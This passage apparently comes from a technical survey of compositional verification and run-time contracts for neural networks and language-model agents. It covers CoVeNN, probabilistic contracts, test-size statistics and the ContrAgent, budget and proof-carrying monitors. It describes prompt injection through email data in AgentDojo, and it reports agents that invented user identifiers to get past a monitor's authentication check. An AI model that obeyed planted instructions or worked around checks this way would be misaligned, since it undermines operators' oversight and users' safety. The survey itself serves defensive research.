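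The size of the input region is probably an even bigger obstacle. Near a single picture, many units are always active or always inactive, which removes most of the cases a verifier must check. A global requirement covers all pictures, and few units are fixed across all of them. In 2017, researchers found that existing verifiers could not feasibly check global robustness. By 2023, specialised methods had verified both global robustness and global fairness for some networks.

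### Splitting one network into parts

In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025), Duong, Shriver and colleagues present CoVeNN, a tool that applies assume-guarantee reasoning inside a single neural network. It cuts the network between layers and gives the parts to an existing verifier one at a time. This is meant to save memory, because leading verifiers run on graphics cards and stop when the card's memory is full.

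Each part's contract assumes that the part's inputs lie in certain ranges and guarantees ranges for its outputs, which become the assumption of the next part. If every part meets its contract, the first assumption is the original input condition, and the last guarantee is the required output condition, then the whole network meets the requirement. CoVeNN chooses the cuts automatically, favoring cuts that few values cross, cuts late in the network, and parts as large as the verifier can handle.

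The difficulty is finding ranges narrow enough to be useful. In an example from the paper, the network has two inputs, and the task is to prove that its first output is always larger than its second. Two hidden values cross the cut:

| Step | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| Safe but wide ranges from the verifier | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 |
| Extremes found by sampling | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 |
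| A guess between the two | −3 to 3 | −5 to 5 |
| What the verifier can prove | −4 to 4 | −7 to 7 |

The wide ranges are too loose to prove the requirement, and the sampled ranges are probably too narrow, since some untested input may exceed them. CoVeNN tries ranges in between. When the verifier cannot prove that the first value is at least −3, it reports how far short it fell, here by 1. CoVeNN then lowers the limit to −4, which the verifier has now proved. The final ranges are narrow enough for the second part, so the proof succeeds. If they were too wide, CoVeNN would start another round, up to four in the experiments.

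The tests covered seven networks with 20 requirements each, 140 requirements in all. Four of the networks were residual networks, which have connections that skip layers. These four classify small images. The other three were autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct images. Every requirement was a form of local robustness. The table gives the number proved for each network. NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN are leading verifiers that handle the whole network at once, and CoVeNN used NeuralSAT to verify the network's parts.

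| Network | Parameters | CoVeNN | NeuralSAT alone | α,β-CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic autoencoder | 10,000 | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| Wide autoencoder | 39,000 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Deep autoencoder | 15,000 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual, 6 blocks | 113,000 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Residual, 12 blocks | 230,000 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual, 18 blocks | 348,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual, 36 blocks | 706,000 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
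| Total | | 95 | 14 | 11 |

CoVeNN proved nearly seven times as many requirements as the better of the two whole-network verifiers, on problems that Duong and colleagues deliberately chose to be beyond the reach of existing tools. On the six-block network, which fits into memory, CoVeNN and NeuralSAT did equally well. The results show that splitting makes some larger networks verifiable, but the ratio is weak evidence about typical problems.

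A separate test on residual networks shows the effect on memory. On a GPU with 24 GB of memory, both whole-network verifiers could handle networks of up to 9 blocks, but from 12 blocks on they ran out of memory on all ten test problems. CoVeNN could handle networks of up to 36 blocks, and it proved six of the ten problems at that size. Running the two whole-network verifiers on a CPU with 128 GB of memory did not help, because either the operating system stopped them or a single calculation of bounds took over half an hour.

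Narrowing the ranges accounts for much of the gain. CoVeNN proved 95 requirements with it and 45 without it. With α,β-CROWN as the underlying verifier, CoVeNN proved only 59, perhaps because that tool does not fully support a type of layer in the autoencoders. Trying to narrow more ranges per round does not always help. CoVeNN proved 83 requirements when it selected 64 values per round, 95 with 128, and only 91 or 92 with 256, because the additional checks used up the hour allowed for each problem.

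CoVeNN can answer only "proved" or "unknown". It never finds a counterexample, and no verifier in the study settled the remaining 42 problems.

### Layers are not agents

CoVeNN's contracts resemble those of the booking network but serve a different purpose. CoVeNN splits a neural network into parts that form a chain without feedback, and a program computes all the ranges for the hidden values passed between them. Those values have no meaning that a supplier could put in a specification. If someone retrains the network, the old ranges may no longer hold and CoVeNN has to start again. With R, L and M, by contrast, the engineers choose the messages, the client's replies create a loop, and each contract should still apply when the component that meets it is replaced. Duong and colleagues also distinguish their method from earlier work that splits the task rather than the network, such as driving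 around a track one segment at a time.

Splitting layers might still help with secrecy. An engineer could duplicate a network and split the combined network into parts, but the contracts at the cut would probably need to limit the differences between the copies as well as the range of each hidden value. CoVeNN's ranges describe each hidden value separately. If a value lies between −4 and 4 in both copies, the ranges allow a difference of 8, even if the two values are always nearly equal.

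### The distance to language models

Duong and colleagues report that the deepest network in the annual competition for neural network verifiers has grown from 6 to 21 layers. Their own largest network has 110 layers and about a million units, but only 706,000 parameters. Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, since both whole-network verifiers failed on the deep autoencoder, which has only 15,000 parameters.

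CoVeNN cut the biggest network in these tests into three parts. A language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is about 10,000 times as large. It would need about 30,000 parts of that size, and the ranges could become less accurate at every cut.

The architecture of language models also makes them harder to verify than the networks in the CoVeNN tests. Those networks all use only ReLU units between layers, which are comparatively easy to bound. Attention is harder to bound because it multiplies values that both depend on the input. A language model also produces one token at a time and reads its own output before producing the next. An exact description of a 100-token answer therefore has to include 100 passes through the network, and a secrecy check needs two such answers. Local robustness has no obvious equivalent for text, because changing a single word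 can reverse the meaning of a message.

For these reasons, proving from a large language model's weights that it picks suitable slots or ignores a secret in its context seems out of reach for now. But the secrecy contract for L does not need such a proof, because L cannot reveal a secret that never reaches it. The engineers can instead try to prove that the ordinary program that runs the model puts only X into the context, makes its random draws independently of S, and carries nothing over from other sessions.

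## Using test evidence in contracts

Keeping S out of L's context protects the secret, but L must also meet other requirements, such as offering only free slots. Engineers can test whether L does this, though they cannot yet prove it from the weights of a large model. Passing 3,000 tests would not prove K ∩ A ⊆ G, which covers every trace, but it would give them good reason to think that L rarely breaks its guarantee in conditions like those of the tests. A probabilistic contract states this weaker claim in a form that other contracts can use.

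### Contracts that hold with a probability

Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, start with an ordinary saturated contract (A, G) and divide the component's inputs into two groups. Random inputs follow a probability distribution that is part of the contract. The environment can set the other inputs, called free inputs here, however it likes. A component M satisfies the contract at level β if

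Pr(every run of M with random inputs ω is in G) ≥ β,

where ω is the complete history of the random inputs in one run. A customer can give the distribution to a supplier and ask for a component that keeps its guarantee in, say, 90% of cases. For a language model, the draws that select each token can be one of the random inputs.

Free inputs can make the level lower than the pass rate in tests. Suppose a client can ask for a meeting in either of two wordings, and L offers a taken slot in 1% of runs with each. If the two wordings fail on different random draws, L fails for one or the other on 2% of draws, so its level is 98%, not 99%. With a hundred such wordings, the level could be zero, even though tests would still show a 1% failure rate. To use that rate in a contract, the engineers have to treat the wording as random too and specify its distribution.

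Delahaye and Caillaud prove that if two components satisfy their contracts at levels β₁ and β₂, the connected pair satisfies the composed contract at level β₁β₂. This result requires that the components have separate, independent random inputs and that neither controls an input the other treats as random. In *Probabilistic contracts* (2011), Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay cover reliability and availability and reduce checking satisfaction and refinement to standard verification problems.

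*Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) instead puts the probabilities inside the assumption and the guarantee. The earlier pedestrian-detector contracts had this form, since the controller assumed a minimum recognition rate. The form is convenient when one component's measured rate has to satisfy another's assumption. Exact formulas exist for only a few kinds of probabilistic model, so the paper uses conservative approximations.

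### How many tests ten components need

Suppose a network has ten components and meets its requirement whenever all ten keep their contracts. If each component breaks its contract in at most 0.1% of runs, the network fails in at most 10 × 0.1% = 1% of runs. This follows from the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are related. If each component breaks its contract in exactly 0.1% of runs, the share of runs with at least one broken contract is 1% when no two components fail in the same run and 0.1% when all ten always fail together. With independent failures it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.996%, so assuming independence barely lowers the bound.

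The engineers also need evidence for the 0.1%. A component that fails with probability p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1%, this drops below 5% at n = 2,995. If a component passes all 2,995 tests, the engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 0.1%, because a component with a higher rate would pass them all less than 5% of the time.

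The test results for any of the ten components could be misleading, and the union bound applies to these errors as well. To be 95% confident in all ten claims together, the engineers can accept a 0.5% chance of error for each, which raises the number of tests to 5,296 per component.

| Claim | Confidence | Tests without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| One component fails at most 0.1% of the time | 95% | 2,995 |
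| One component fails at most 0.1% of the time | 99.5% | 5,296 |
| Each of ten components fails at most 0.1% of the time | 95% for all ten | 52,960 in total |
| The whole network fails at most 1% of the time | 95% | 299 |

The last row shows that component tests can be a very inefficient way to support a claim about the whole network. Testing the network 299 times supports the same 1% claim as 52,960 component tests. Component tests make more sense when runs of the whole network are expensive or dangerous, or when the same component appears in many networks. They also combine well with proofs. If the engineers can prove that nine of the ten components satisfy their contracts, they can assign the whole 1% allowance to L, and 299 tests of L are enough.

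These numbers assume that no test fails. If the engineers allow one failure, they need about 4,740 tests instead of 2,995. They also have to choose the plan in advance, because the calculation is invalid if they keep testing until the results look good. If they repair L after a failure, they have to restart the count, because the repaired L is a new component.

The tests must also be independent. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier ones, so ten rounds of one conversation are not ten independent tests. The engineers can instead count each whole conversation, started with a fresh context, as one test. The formula is meant for random outcomes, so getting different plans from identical instructions, which Bensalem and colleagues also worry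 about, is not a problem on its own. It would be a problem if the provider changed the model halfway through the tests.

### Safeguards that share a base model

Suppose two filters check L's text for private details before M sends it, and each misses 1% of the messages that contain any. Multiplying the rates to get the share that both miss, 0.01% or one message in 10,000, is correct only if the misses are independent. If both filters miss the same messages, the combined rate is still 1%. The union bound does not help here, because it limits the chance that at least one filter fails, while private details get through only when both fail.

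Independence is doubtful if both filters use the same base model. Suppose the model has a blind spot, such as medical abbreviations, that makes both filters miss the same 0.5% of leaking messages. On all other messages, their misses are independent and bring each filter's total miss rate to 1%. Together they then miss about 0.503% of leaking messages, which is 50 times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying their miss rates. Testing the filters separately would show a 1% miss rate for each but would not measure the overlap.

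The engineers can measure the overlap by running both filters on the same leaking messages and counting those that get past both. To support a joint miss rate of 0.01%, they need 29,956 messages without a joint miss, which removes most of the reduction in testing that multiplying the rates seemed to offer.

Bensalem and colleagues say that when failures are positively correlated, assuming independence overestimates the probability of joint failure and so gives pessimistic bounds. This is right for their own system, which is unsafe if *any* layer fails. It is wrong for two filters that back each other up, because assuming independence makes them look safer than they are. To reduce correlation, Bensalem and colleagues suggest using different language models in different layers, or a safety check based on a physical model that shares no parameters with the language model. They expect some correlation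 to remain between different language models because these share much of their training data.

### Testing pairs of runs

Secrecy requires a different kind of test, because no single run violates it. Suppose again that L reads both calendar bits and must keep S out of its offers by itself. In a paired test, the engineers create two calendars that differ only in the secret, run L on both, and compare the offers.

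If L is deterministic, or if the engineers can fix its random draws, each pair is one test that passes or fails. If eighty pairs produce no violation, the engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the violation rate is at most 3.7%, since 0.963⁸⁰ is about 5%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 2,995 pairs without a violation, or 5,990 runs. If L leaks only when the calendar contains a particular diagnosis, and one pair in a hundred has it, eighty pairs will miss the leak 45% of the time.

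If L samples its answers, two offers can differ by chance. The engineers then have to hold P fixed, run L many times for each value of S and compare the two distributions of offers. The earlier network offers a free morning with probability 0.9 if S = 0 and 0.6 if S = 1. In 80 runs for each value, it would offer the morning about 72 and 48 times, a gap far too large to be chance. If the probabilities were 0.97 and 0.90, the counts would be about 78 and 72, and the engineers could not rule out chance.

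The HyperPCTL formula for this requirement holds only if two probabilities are exactly equal, which no number of tests can show. The contract therefore needs a tolerance. For example, it could allow the probability of a morning offer to differ by up to one percentage point between the two values of S. If both probabilities are near 50%, measuring the difference to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 19,200 runs for each value of S.

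The engineers should make this comparison separately for each public situation. If a sensitive appointment makes morning offers more likely on Mondays and less likely on Fridays, the average over all days may show no difference, even though the client, who knows which day it is, could detect one.

When the output is text, there are too many possible messages to compare their frequencies one by one. One option is to train a classifier to guess S from the message and test it on new messages. If the two values of S are equally common and the classifier is right clearly more than half the time, L leaks. For the network with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the best possible guess is right 65% of the time. A classifier that does no better than chance is weaker evidence that L doesn't leak, because another classifier might succeed.

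### Replacing a network with its error rates

Test results can also take the place of a component inside a larger calculation. An early example concerns TaxiNet, a neural network that looks at pictures of a runway and estimates how far an aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is heading. A controller uses these estimates to steer. Pasareanu (2023), in *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describes how she and her colleagues estimated the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees:

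1. They divided positions and headings into a few ranges.
2. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 pictures with known positions. For each true range, they counted how often the network reported each possible range.
3. They replaced the camera and the network with a random choice that has these frequencies.
4. They connected this random choice to models of the controller and the aircraft, and a probabilistic model checker calculated the risk.

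The last step is necessary because the steering determines what the camera sees next, so TaxiNet's accuracy alone does not give the risk of leaving the runway. The size of the replacement depends on the number of ranges, not the number of parameters, so the method also works for large networks. The counts are only estimates, so the researchers used a second tool to calculate a confidence interval for the final probability.

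They also analysed a version with a check on TaxiNet's internal activity, which rejects pictures that the network is likely to misread. Of the 11,108 pictures, 9,125 (82.1%) passed. After several rejections, the system can hand control to the pilot. Pasareanu reports that this made the aircraft safer, but rejecting almost a fifth of all pictures could interrupt it often.

The replacement has a weakness similar to the problem with the two filters, because it makes a new random choice at each step that depends only on the aircraft's true position and heading. Suppose two misreadings in a row would take the aircraft off the runway, and TaxiNet misreads 2% of the pictures from that position. The calculated probability of leaving the runway is then 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%. But consecutive pictures show the same skid marks in the same light, so one misreading makes another more likely, and the true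 probability could be close to 2%. The 11,108 pictures may also be unrepresentative, and Pasareanu describes the result as an average-case analysis.

The same talk describes a worst-case analysis that leaves out the network and calculates the weakest assumption about the network's estimates that keeps the aircraft safe. The assumption allows harmless errors. For example, when the aircraft is well to one side and heading at a steep angle, the network may estimate that the position is central or that the heading is straight, but not both. The assumption gives engineers a more useful target for testing than overall accuracy.

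### Combining proofs, tests and suppliers' claims

*ScenicProver* can use several kinds of evidence in one argument. Its case study is an emergency-braking system that has to keep a car more than 5 metres from the car ahead. The car measures this distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings.

| Part | Contract | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Error of at most 0.1 m if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide | Supplier's claim |
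| Laser | Error of at most 0.1 m without rain or snow | Supplier's claim |
| Median filter | Outputs the median | Machine-checked proof |
| All sensors together, in other conditions | Error of at most 0.1 m | Tests in simulation |
| Controller | Brakes fully when the measured distance is too short | Machine-checked proof |
| Brakes | Slow the car as expected in at least 99% of runs | Assumption |

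If the radar and the laser are both accurate, the median is accurate too, whatever the camera reports. The engineers can prove this, so they don't have to test the 35% of conditions in which both suppliers' claims apply. They can spend all their computing time on the other 65%.

After eight hours of simulation, *ScenicProver* established that the distance reading is accurate in at least 95.59% of runs. The union bound combines this with the 99% for the brakes: 95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59%. Each figure has a confidence of 99.9%, and multiplying these gives 99.8% for the result, assuming the two pieces of evidence are independent. Testing the sensors in all conditions for the same eight hours gave 91.55%, which the combined method passed within 15 minutes.

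It is not clear how much of this gain is real. Both analyses used the same simulated traffic, so they should give about the same accuracy for the sensors. Testing in all conditions gave 93.88%, while the combined analysis, which counts untested runs as successes, gave 96.43%. This difference is too large to be sampling error and accounts for about 2.5 of the 3 percentage points gained. The smaller margin of error accounts for the rest. Perhaps the simulated sensors sometimes fail in conditions where the suppliers' claims rule out failure, in which case the combined analysis counted some failures as successes. Testing a small sample of the "proved" conditions would show whether the sensors fail there.

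The sensors in this study are simple simulated stand-ins, and *ScenicProver* leaves the gap between simulation and real roads to future work.

### Three layers for one agent

Bensalem and colleagues propose probabilistic contracts for language-model agents, and their example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver asks it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water if needed and not disturb residents who are resting. Three layers check the robot's plan:

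- The **user layer** compares the plan with the request, the rules and ethical constraints before the robot does anything. It rejects a plan to enter a room during a rest period.
- The **operational layer** uses sensor data to check whether the robot may act in its current surroundings. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way.
- The **functional layer** prevents collisions and limits the force of the robot's arm while it moves.

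Each layer assumes what the previous layer guarantees. Bensalem and colleagues argue that at least three independently certified layers are needed, because the information each check needs becomes available at a different time. For example, a check of the plan alone cannot detect that someone will step into the corridor.

This shows that checks must happen at three different times, but a single program could do them all. Bensalem and colleagues reply that such a program would be a three-layer architecture with hidden boundaries, which makes their claim true more or less by definition. They make a better, practical argument that explicit boundaries let engineers measure each layer's failure rate and see which one needs work.

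As an example, they assume that the layers keep their guarantees with probabilities of 95%, 90% and 92%, that each pair fails together in 2% of runs, and that all three fail together in 0.4%.

| Method | Probability that the robot is safe |
|---|---|
| Union bound | At least 77% |
| Union bound plus the three pairwise overlaps | 83% |
| Exact formula using all overlaps | 82.6% |
| Multiplying conditional probabilities, 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 | 85.7% |

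The 83% that Bensalem and colleagues present as a lower bound is an upper bound, and the exact value is 82.6%. Adding all three pairwise overlaps includes an extra count of each run in which all three layers fail. An engineer who used the 83% as a certificate would overstate the robot's safety. Adding only two of the three overlaps gives a valid lower bound of 81%.

The last two rows should also be equal, since both methods are exact. They differ because the inputs are inconsistent. The assumed overlaps imply conditional probabilities of about 91.6% and 94.9%, not 94% and 96%. All these numbers are illustrative, so the errors do not affect any real robot, but anyone who adopts the method should correct the second formula.

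Each layer checks one run at a time, so an engineer would have to add a contract about pairs of runs to protect the secret in the booking network.

Bensalem and colleagues also limit their proposal to single agents and describe the multi-agent case as an open problem. The user layer checks whether an authorised person made the request, but it does not certify messages from other agents. Several individually harmless messages could together lead an agent to a false belief and then an unsafe action. Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that traces each instruction back to a verified person. This would not be enough for the booking network, where the client is a real person who may still send false information. Agents that share infrastructure may also fail together, and the system-level calculation would have to include that correlation.

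### When upstream components change

A failure rate from tests applies to the distribution of inputs used in those tests. If the inputs later come from a different distribution (distribution shift), the contract's assumption no longer holds. L may still work as well as before, but the test results no longer apply.

In a network, upstream components determine much of the input that downstream components receive. Suppose L fails on 0.01% of short messages and 5% of long ones. During the tests, 1% of R's messages are long, so L's overall failure rate is about 0.06%, below 0.1%. Then the engineers install a new version of R that writes long messages 20% of the time. L's failure rate rises to about 1%, although nobody has changed L and every message from R may be correct.

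If every component's guarantees hold for *every* input its assumptions allow, engineers who replace one component need new evidence only for that component. Test evidence usually covers only a typical mix of inputs. A new R can change the mix that L receives and so invalidate L's test results, even if R's contract has not changed.

Delahaye and Caillaud's theory guards against this mistake. L and R can be composed only if L's contract does not treat X as random, because R controls X. They make X a free input by adding a small component, a wrapper, that can pass on either R's message or a random one. L must then keep its guarantee whatever R sends. This requirement is safe, but tests cannot establish that L meets it when X is text.

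The engineers have several less demanding options:

- They can measure L's failure rate separately for short and long messages. When R changes, they only have to recalculate the average, but they need enough tests of each type.
- They can add a guarantee to R's contract that at most 1% of its messages are long. L's contract can then assume this, in the style of the 2017 paper.
- They can test L on messages from the actual R and repeat the tests whenever R changes.
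- They can test L against a probabilistic model of its surroundings, an approach that *Modular Specification and Compositional Analysis of Stochastic Systems* applied to an industrial system. The result is then only as good as the model.

Bensalem and colleagues want contracts in which a small violation of the assumption causes only a small loss of the guarantee. A simple version holds for failure rates. If no set of inputs becomes more than δ more probable, the failure rate rises by at most δ. This bound can be very loose. In the example, long messages become 19 percentage points more likely, but the failure rate rises by less than one point. Bensalem and colleagues note that there is still no suitable measure of distance between the meanings of two texts.

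The client's replies cause two further problems. First, they depend on L's earlier offers. Recorded conversations contain replies to what the old L wrote, so the engineers should test a new L with live or simulated clients instead. Second, a client may deliberately search for a wording that makes L fail, and may need only one success. The failure rate for ordinary clients is a poor guide to the risk from such a client. For anything the client must not be able to influence, the engineers should treat the reply as a free input and rely on guarantees that hold for every possible text, such as M's restriction to fixed sentences.

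## Enforcing contracts on language-model agents at run time

M sends only fixed sentences, one for each slot, so L cannot add a remark about a hospital visit to an offer, whatever the client writes. This guarantee requires no proof about L. A language model affects the world only through the programs that execute its tool calls and deliver its messages, so engineers can put checks in those programs without verifying the model.

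### Contracts on tool calls

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent was developed from that company's open-source software. The contracts use a version of LTL for runs that end. Their basic statements are simple tests that need no model, such as "the agent calls the refund tool", "the amount is at most $42" or "the caller has this permission". A contract's assumption may use only tests of the environment, such as tool results and user input, while its guarantee may also use tests of the agent's own actions.

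In one of their examples, an approval must occur during the session, and a customer-service agent may issue refunds only after it and only up to $42:

(¬refund U approve) ∧ G (refund → amount ≤ 42)

Software translates the formula into a finite automaton, which reads one action at a time and stores only its current state. Three states are enough for this formula.

| State | Approval | Refund up to $42 | Refund above $42 | If the session ends here |
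|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Go to Approved | Go to Failed | Go to Failed | Contract broken |
| Approved | Stay | Stay | Go to Failed | Contract kept |
| Failed | Stay | Stay | Stay | Contract broken |

Suppose the automaton is in Approved and the agent proposes a refund of $50. The monitor computes the next state before the tool runs and, because that state is Failed, blocks the call. It then deletes the proposal from its record, so the automaton stays in Approved, and sends the agent the name of the contract that the refund would have broken. The agent can try again with $40.

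This contract requires an approval, so a session in which the customer only asks about opening hours ends in Waiting and breaks the contract. If the agent also handles such requests, engineers can add "or there is never a refund", which a similar rule elsewhere in the paper includes.

A liveness requirement, such as one that a confirmation must eventually follow every refund, cannot fail before the session ends. ContrAgent reminds the agent of such requirements at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent does not act on the reminder.

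ContrAgent checks each contract separately, which makes it easy to identify which one failed but can let through a step that makes a violation unavoidable. Suppose one contract requires a confirmation message after every refund and another forbids messages once the customer has closed the chat. If the agent issues a refund after the chat is closed, it can no longer satisfy both. The monitor still allows the refund because the agent could satisfy either contract alone. ContrAgent also searches its library for conflicting contracts before use, but it would not find this conflict because a session with no refunds after the chat is closed can satisfy both.

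### How well the monitor worked

Only one of the four benchmarks, SOPBench, tested ContrAgent on live agents. It covers seven areas of customer service, such as banking and hotels, and each task has a written procedure that either permits or forbids the customer's request. The agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
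|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The main advantage of a check outside the model is that it still works when the model is weaker. But when Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from 23 models, the same contract library detected only about 75% of them. They attribute nearly all the misses to rules that the library lacks.

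The other three benchmarks also used recorded runs:

- **AgentDojo** tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads, such as an email. ContrAgent blocked calls with side effects if their target came from a tool's output, the user had not mentioned it, and it was not on a list of legitimate targets. Across 22 models, the share of successful attacks fell from 18.0% to 5.3%. The list came partly from the benchmark's own reference solutions, which a real office would not have. A version that learned from the attacks reached 1.7%, but it was tested on the same attacks.
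- **R-Judge** contains 571 records of agents' behaviour, of which 301 are unsafe. ContrAgent found 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of its alarms were correct. Its combined score of 91.8% was higher than GPT-4o's 74.4%, but a system that uses a language model with a memory of past cases did better.
- **τ²-bench** normally grades customer-service agents by the final state of a database. Claude 3.7 got this right on all four attempts in 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the area, but it never did so without breaking a rule. Almost all of this came from a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the figures for the three areas rise from 0% to 59%, 26% and 19%.

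The median check took between 0.1 and 0.6 milliseconds per call on a laptop, so speed is not an obstacle. Handling what an agent does after a refusal is harder. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication and found other unsafe routes. Results on SOPBench were much better, perhaps because its procedures are explicit and ContrAgent can tell the agent which step is missing. Agent-C, another system in the survey, steers the model towards a permitted call as it generates one, which raised GPT-5's task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

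### Budgets

An agent that breaks no rule can still run for too long. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes two agents that spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a bill of $47,000. The paper's contracts add limits on tokens, calls, time and money to the usual description of a task. An agent that delegates work must divide its own budget among its helpers, so their budgets cannot add up to more than its own. This rule composes easily because a limit on spending is a trace property.

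An agent can exceed its token budget because the monitor can count a call's tokens only after the call returns. In one experiment, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. Three helpers with budgets of 30,000 tokens each fit within a total of 100,000, but if each can overshoot by 16,000, together they could use 138,000. To enforce the limit strictly, the monitor must block any call that could use more tokens than remain. With a budget of 40,000, for example, it must block a call that could use 16,000 tokens once usage has passed 24,000.

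Ye and Tan tested the contracts on 70 programming problems, where one agent wrote code and another reviewed it. Agents under contract used 90% fewer tokens on average, 3,461 instead of 34,606. No run under contract can have come near the budget of 50,000 tokens, because a single run of that size would have produced three times the variance they report. The saving must therefore have come from the other differences. The agents under contract could make three attempts instead of six and received reminders about their budget. They solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% without a contract. The difference was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

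In a second experiment, on 50 research topics, the helpers' combined budgets never exceeded the total. This result checks the software's arithmetic and provides little evidence about the agents.

### Proofs for each action

Rules about tool calls serve a customer's goals, such as keeping the total within budget or sending a passport only to the consulate, and someone has to work out which calls could endanger those goals. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) leaves this work to the agent. The parties agree on a constraint C that the state of the world must always meet. With each tool call, the agent must supply a formal proof that the call preserves C, and a program called the Airlock executes the call only if the proof is correct.

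Their example is a travel agency's agent that arranges a trip for a family. It may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7. If it has committed €900 and wants to book a hotel for at most €900 more, simple arithmetic proves that the total stays within the limit. No such proof exists for a €1,200 booking, so the agent cannot make it, whether the attempt results from a miscalculation, a malicious email or the pursuit of a commission.

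The Airlock itself writes down the statement to prove. It uses a model of each tool, which lists the states that may occur while the tool runs. The statement has two parts, and both must hold in every state that satisfies C and matches what the agent can see:

1. The model covers the call, meaning that it allows at least one state.
2. Every state that the model allows during the call satisfies C.

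The first part is needed because, if the model allowed no states for some call, the second part would hold trivially and the agent could make the call without any guarantee.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that C then holds at every instant from start to finish, for any agent and any sequence of requests. The theorem has four assumptions:

- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The models include everything that can really happen during a call, including changes that the call did not cause.
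- The contract starts in a state that satisfies C, and the Airlock's own actions between calls preserve it.
- The Airlock runs as specified.

None of these assumptions concerns the agent, which makes the theorem attractive for language models. The second is the hardest to justify. If a hotel adds a tourist tax that the model leaves out, the family overspends even though the proof is valid. Some constraints also depend on a judgement that no formula captures, such as the hotel's rating. A language model with a fixed prompt produces the rating, and both parties agree to treat its answer as the truth. The theorem guarantees that the recorded rating is at least 7, even if the hotel is bad.

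### Checks that may be wrong

The monitor often cannot determine for certain whether a file contains private data. A classifier may give a probability of 45% that one message is private and 25% that another is. If the monitor treats anything below 50% as harmless, it will let the agent send both, although the chance that at least one is private could be as high as 70%.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates the worst case instead. Suppose file a is private with probability 90% and file b with probability 20%. The agent redacts a with a tool that fails 10% of the time, combines the result with b and tries to send the combined file to a supplier. That file is private if b is private, or if a is private and the redaction failed.

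- If the three events are independent, the probability is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 27.2%.
- In the worst case, the tool fails only when a is private, and never when b is. The probability is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 30.0%.

A monitor that blocks at 30% stops the file only if it uses the second figure. For longer runs, calculating the exact worst case takes a lot of computation, because 40 yes-or-no facts have about a trillion combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts, which takes 820 numbers for 40 facts. They prove that the result is never lower than the true worst case, so a monitor that uses it can block harmless actions but will still block every action that the exact calculation would.

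The theorem holds for any correlation between the facts, so it still applies when filters share a blind spot. But it takes the individual probabilities as given and assumes that an attacker cannot influence when a tool fails. The second assumption is doubtful for text from a client, who can try different wordings until the redaction tool misses one.

The guarantee is weaker than those of the earlier systems, but it applies to facts that ContrAgent cannot test and that an agent could not prove to an Airlock. All four systems evaluate one run at a time.

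### Labels on data

Secrecy needs another kind of check. In information-flow control, every piece of data carries a label that records where it came from, and the label follows the data through the system. This is the run-time counterpart of the path search in the wiring diagram. Suppose there are two marks, "secret" and "untrusted", and a label can contain either, both or neither. In the booking network, the rules could be:

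1. The bit S has the mark "secret", the client's replies have the mark "untrusted", and P has no mark.
2. A value computed from several others gets all their marks.
3. Anything a language model writes gets all the marks in its context, since any part of the context may have influenced it.
4. M refuses to send anything marked "secret", and the calendar refuses changes marked "untrusted".

In the safe network, X has no mark and M sends the offer. After the client replies, everything L writes is marked "untrusted". M can still send L's offers, but L can no longer change the calendar, so a client cannot trick L into deleting an appointment. In the leaking network, R can see S when it writes its summary, so the summary and L's offer are marked "secret" and M blocks the offer.

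Under Rule 3, once the model reads one secret document or one untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards in that conversation is labeled secret or untrusted. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, therefore divide the work between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data directly. A quarantined model, which cannot call tools, reads the data and returns values.

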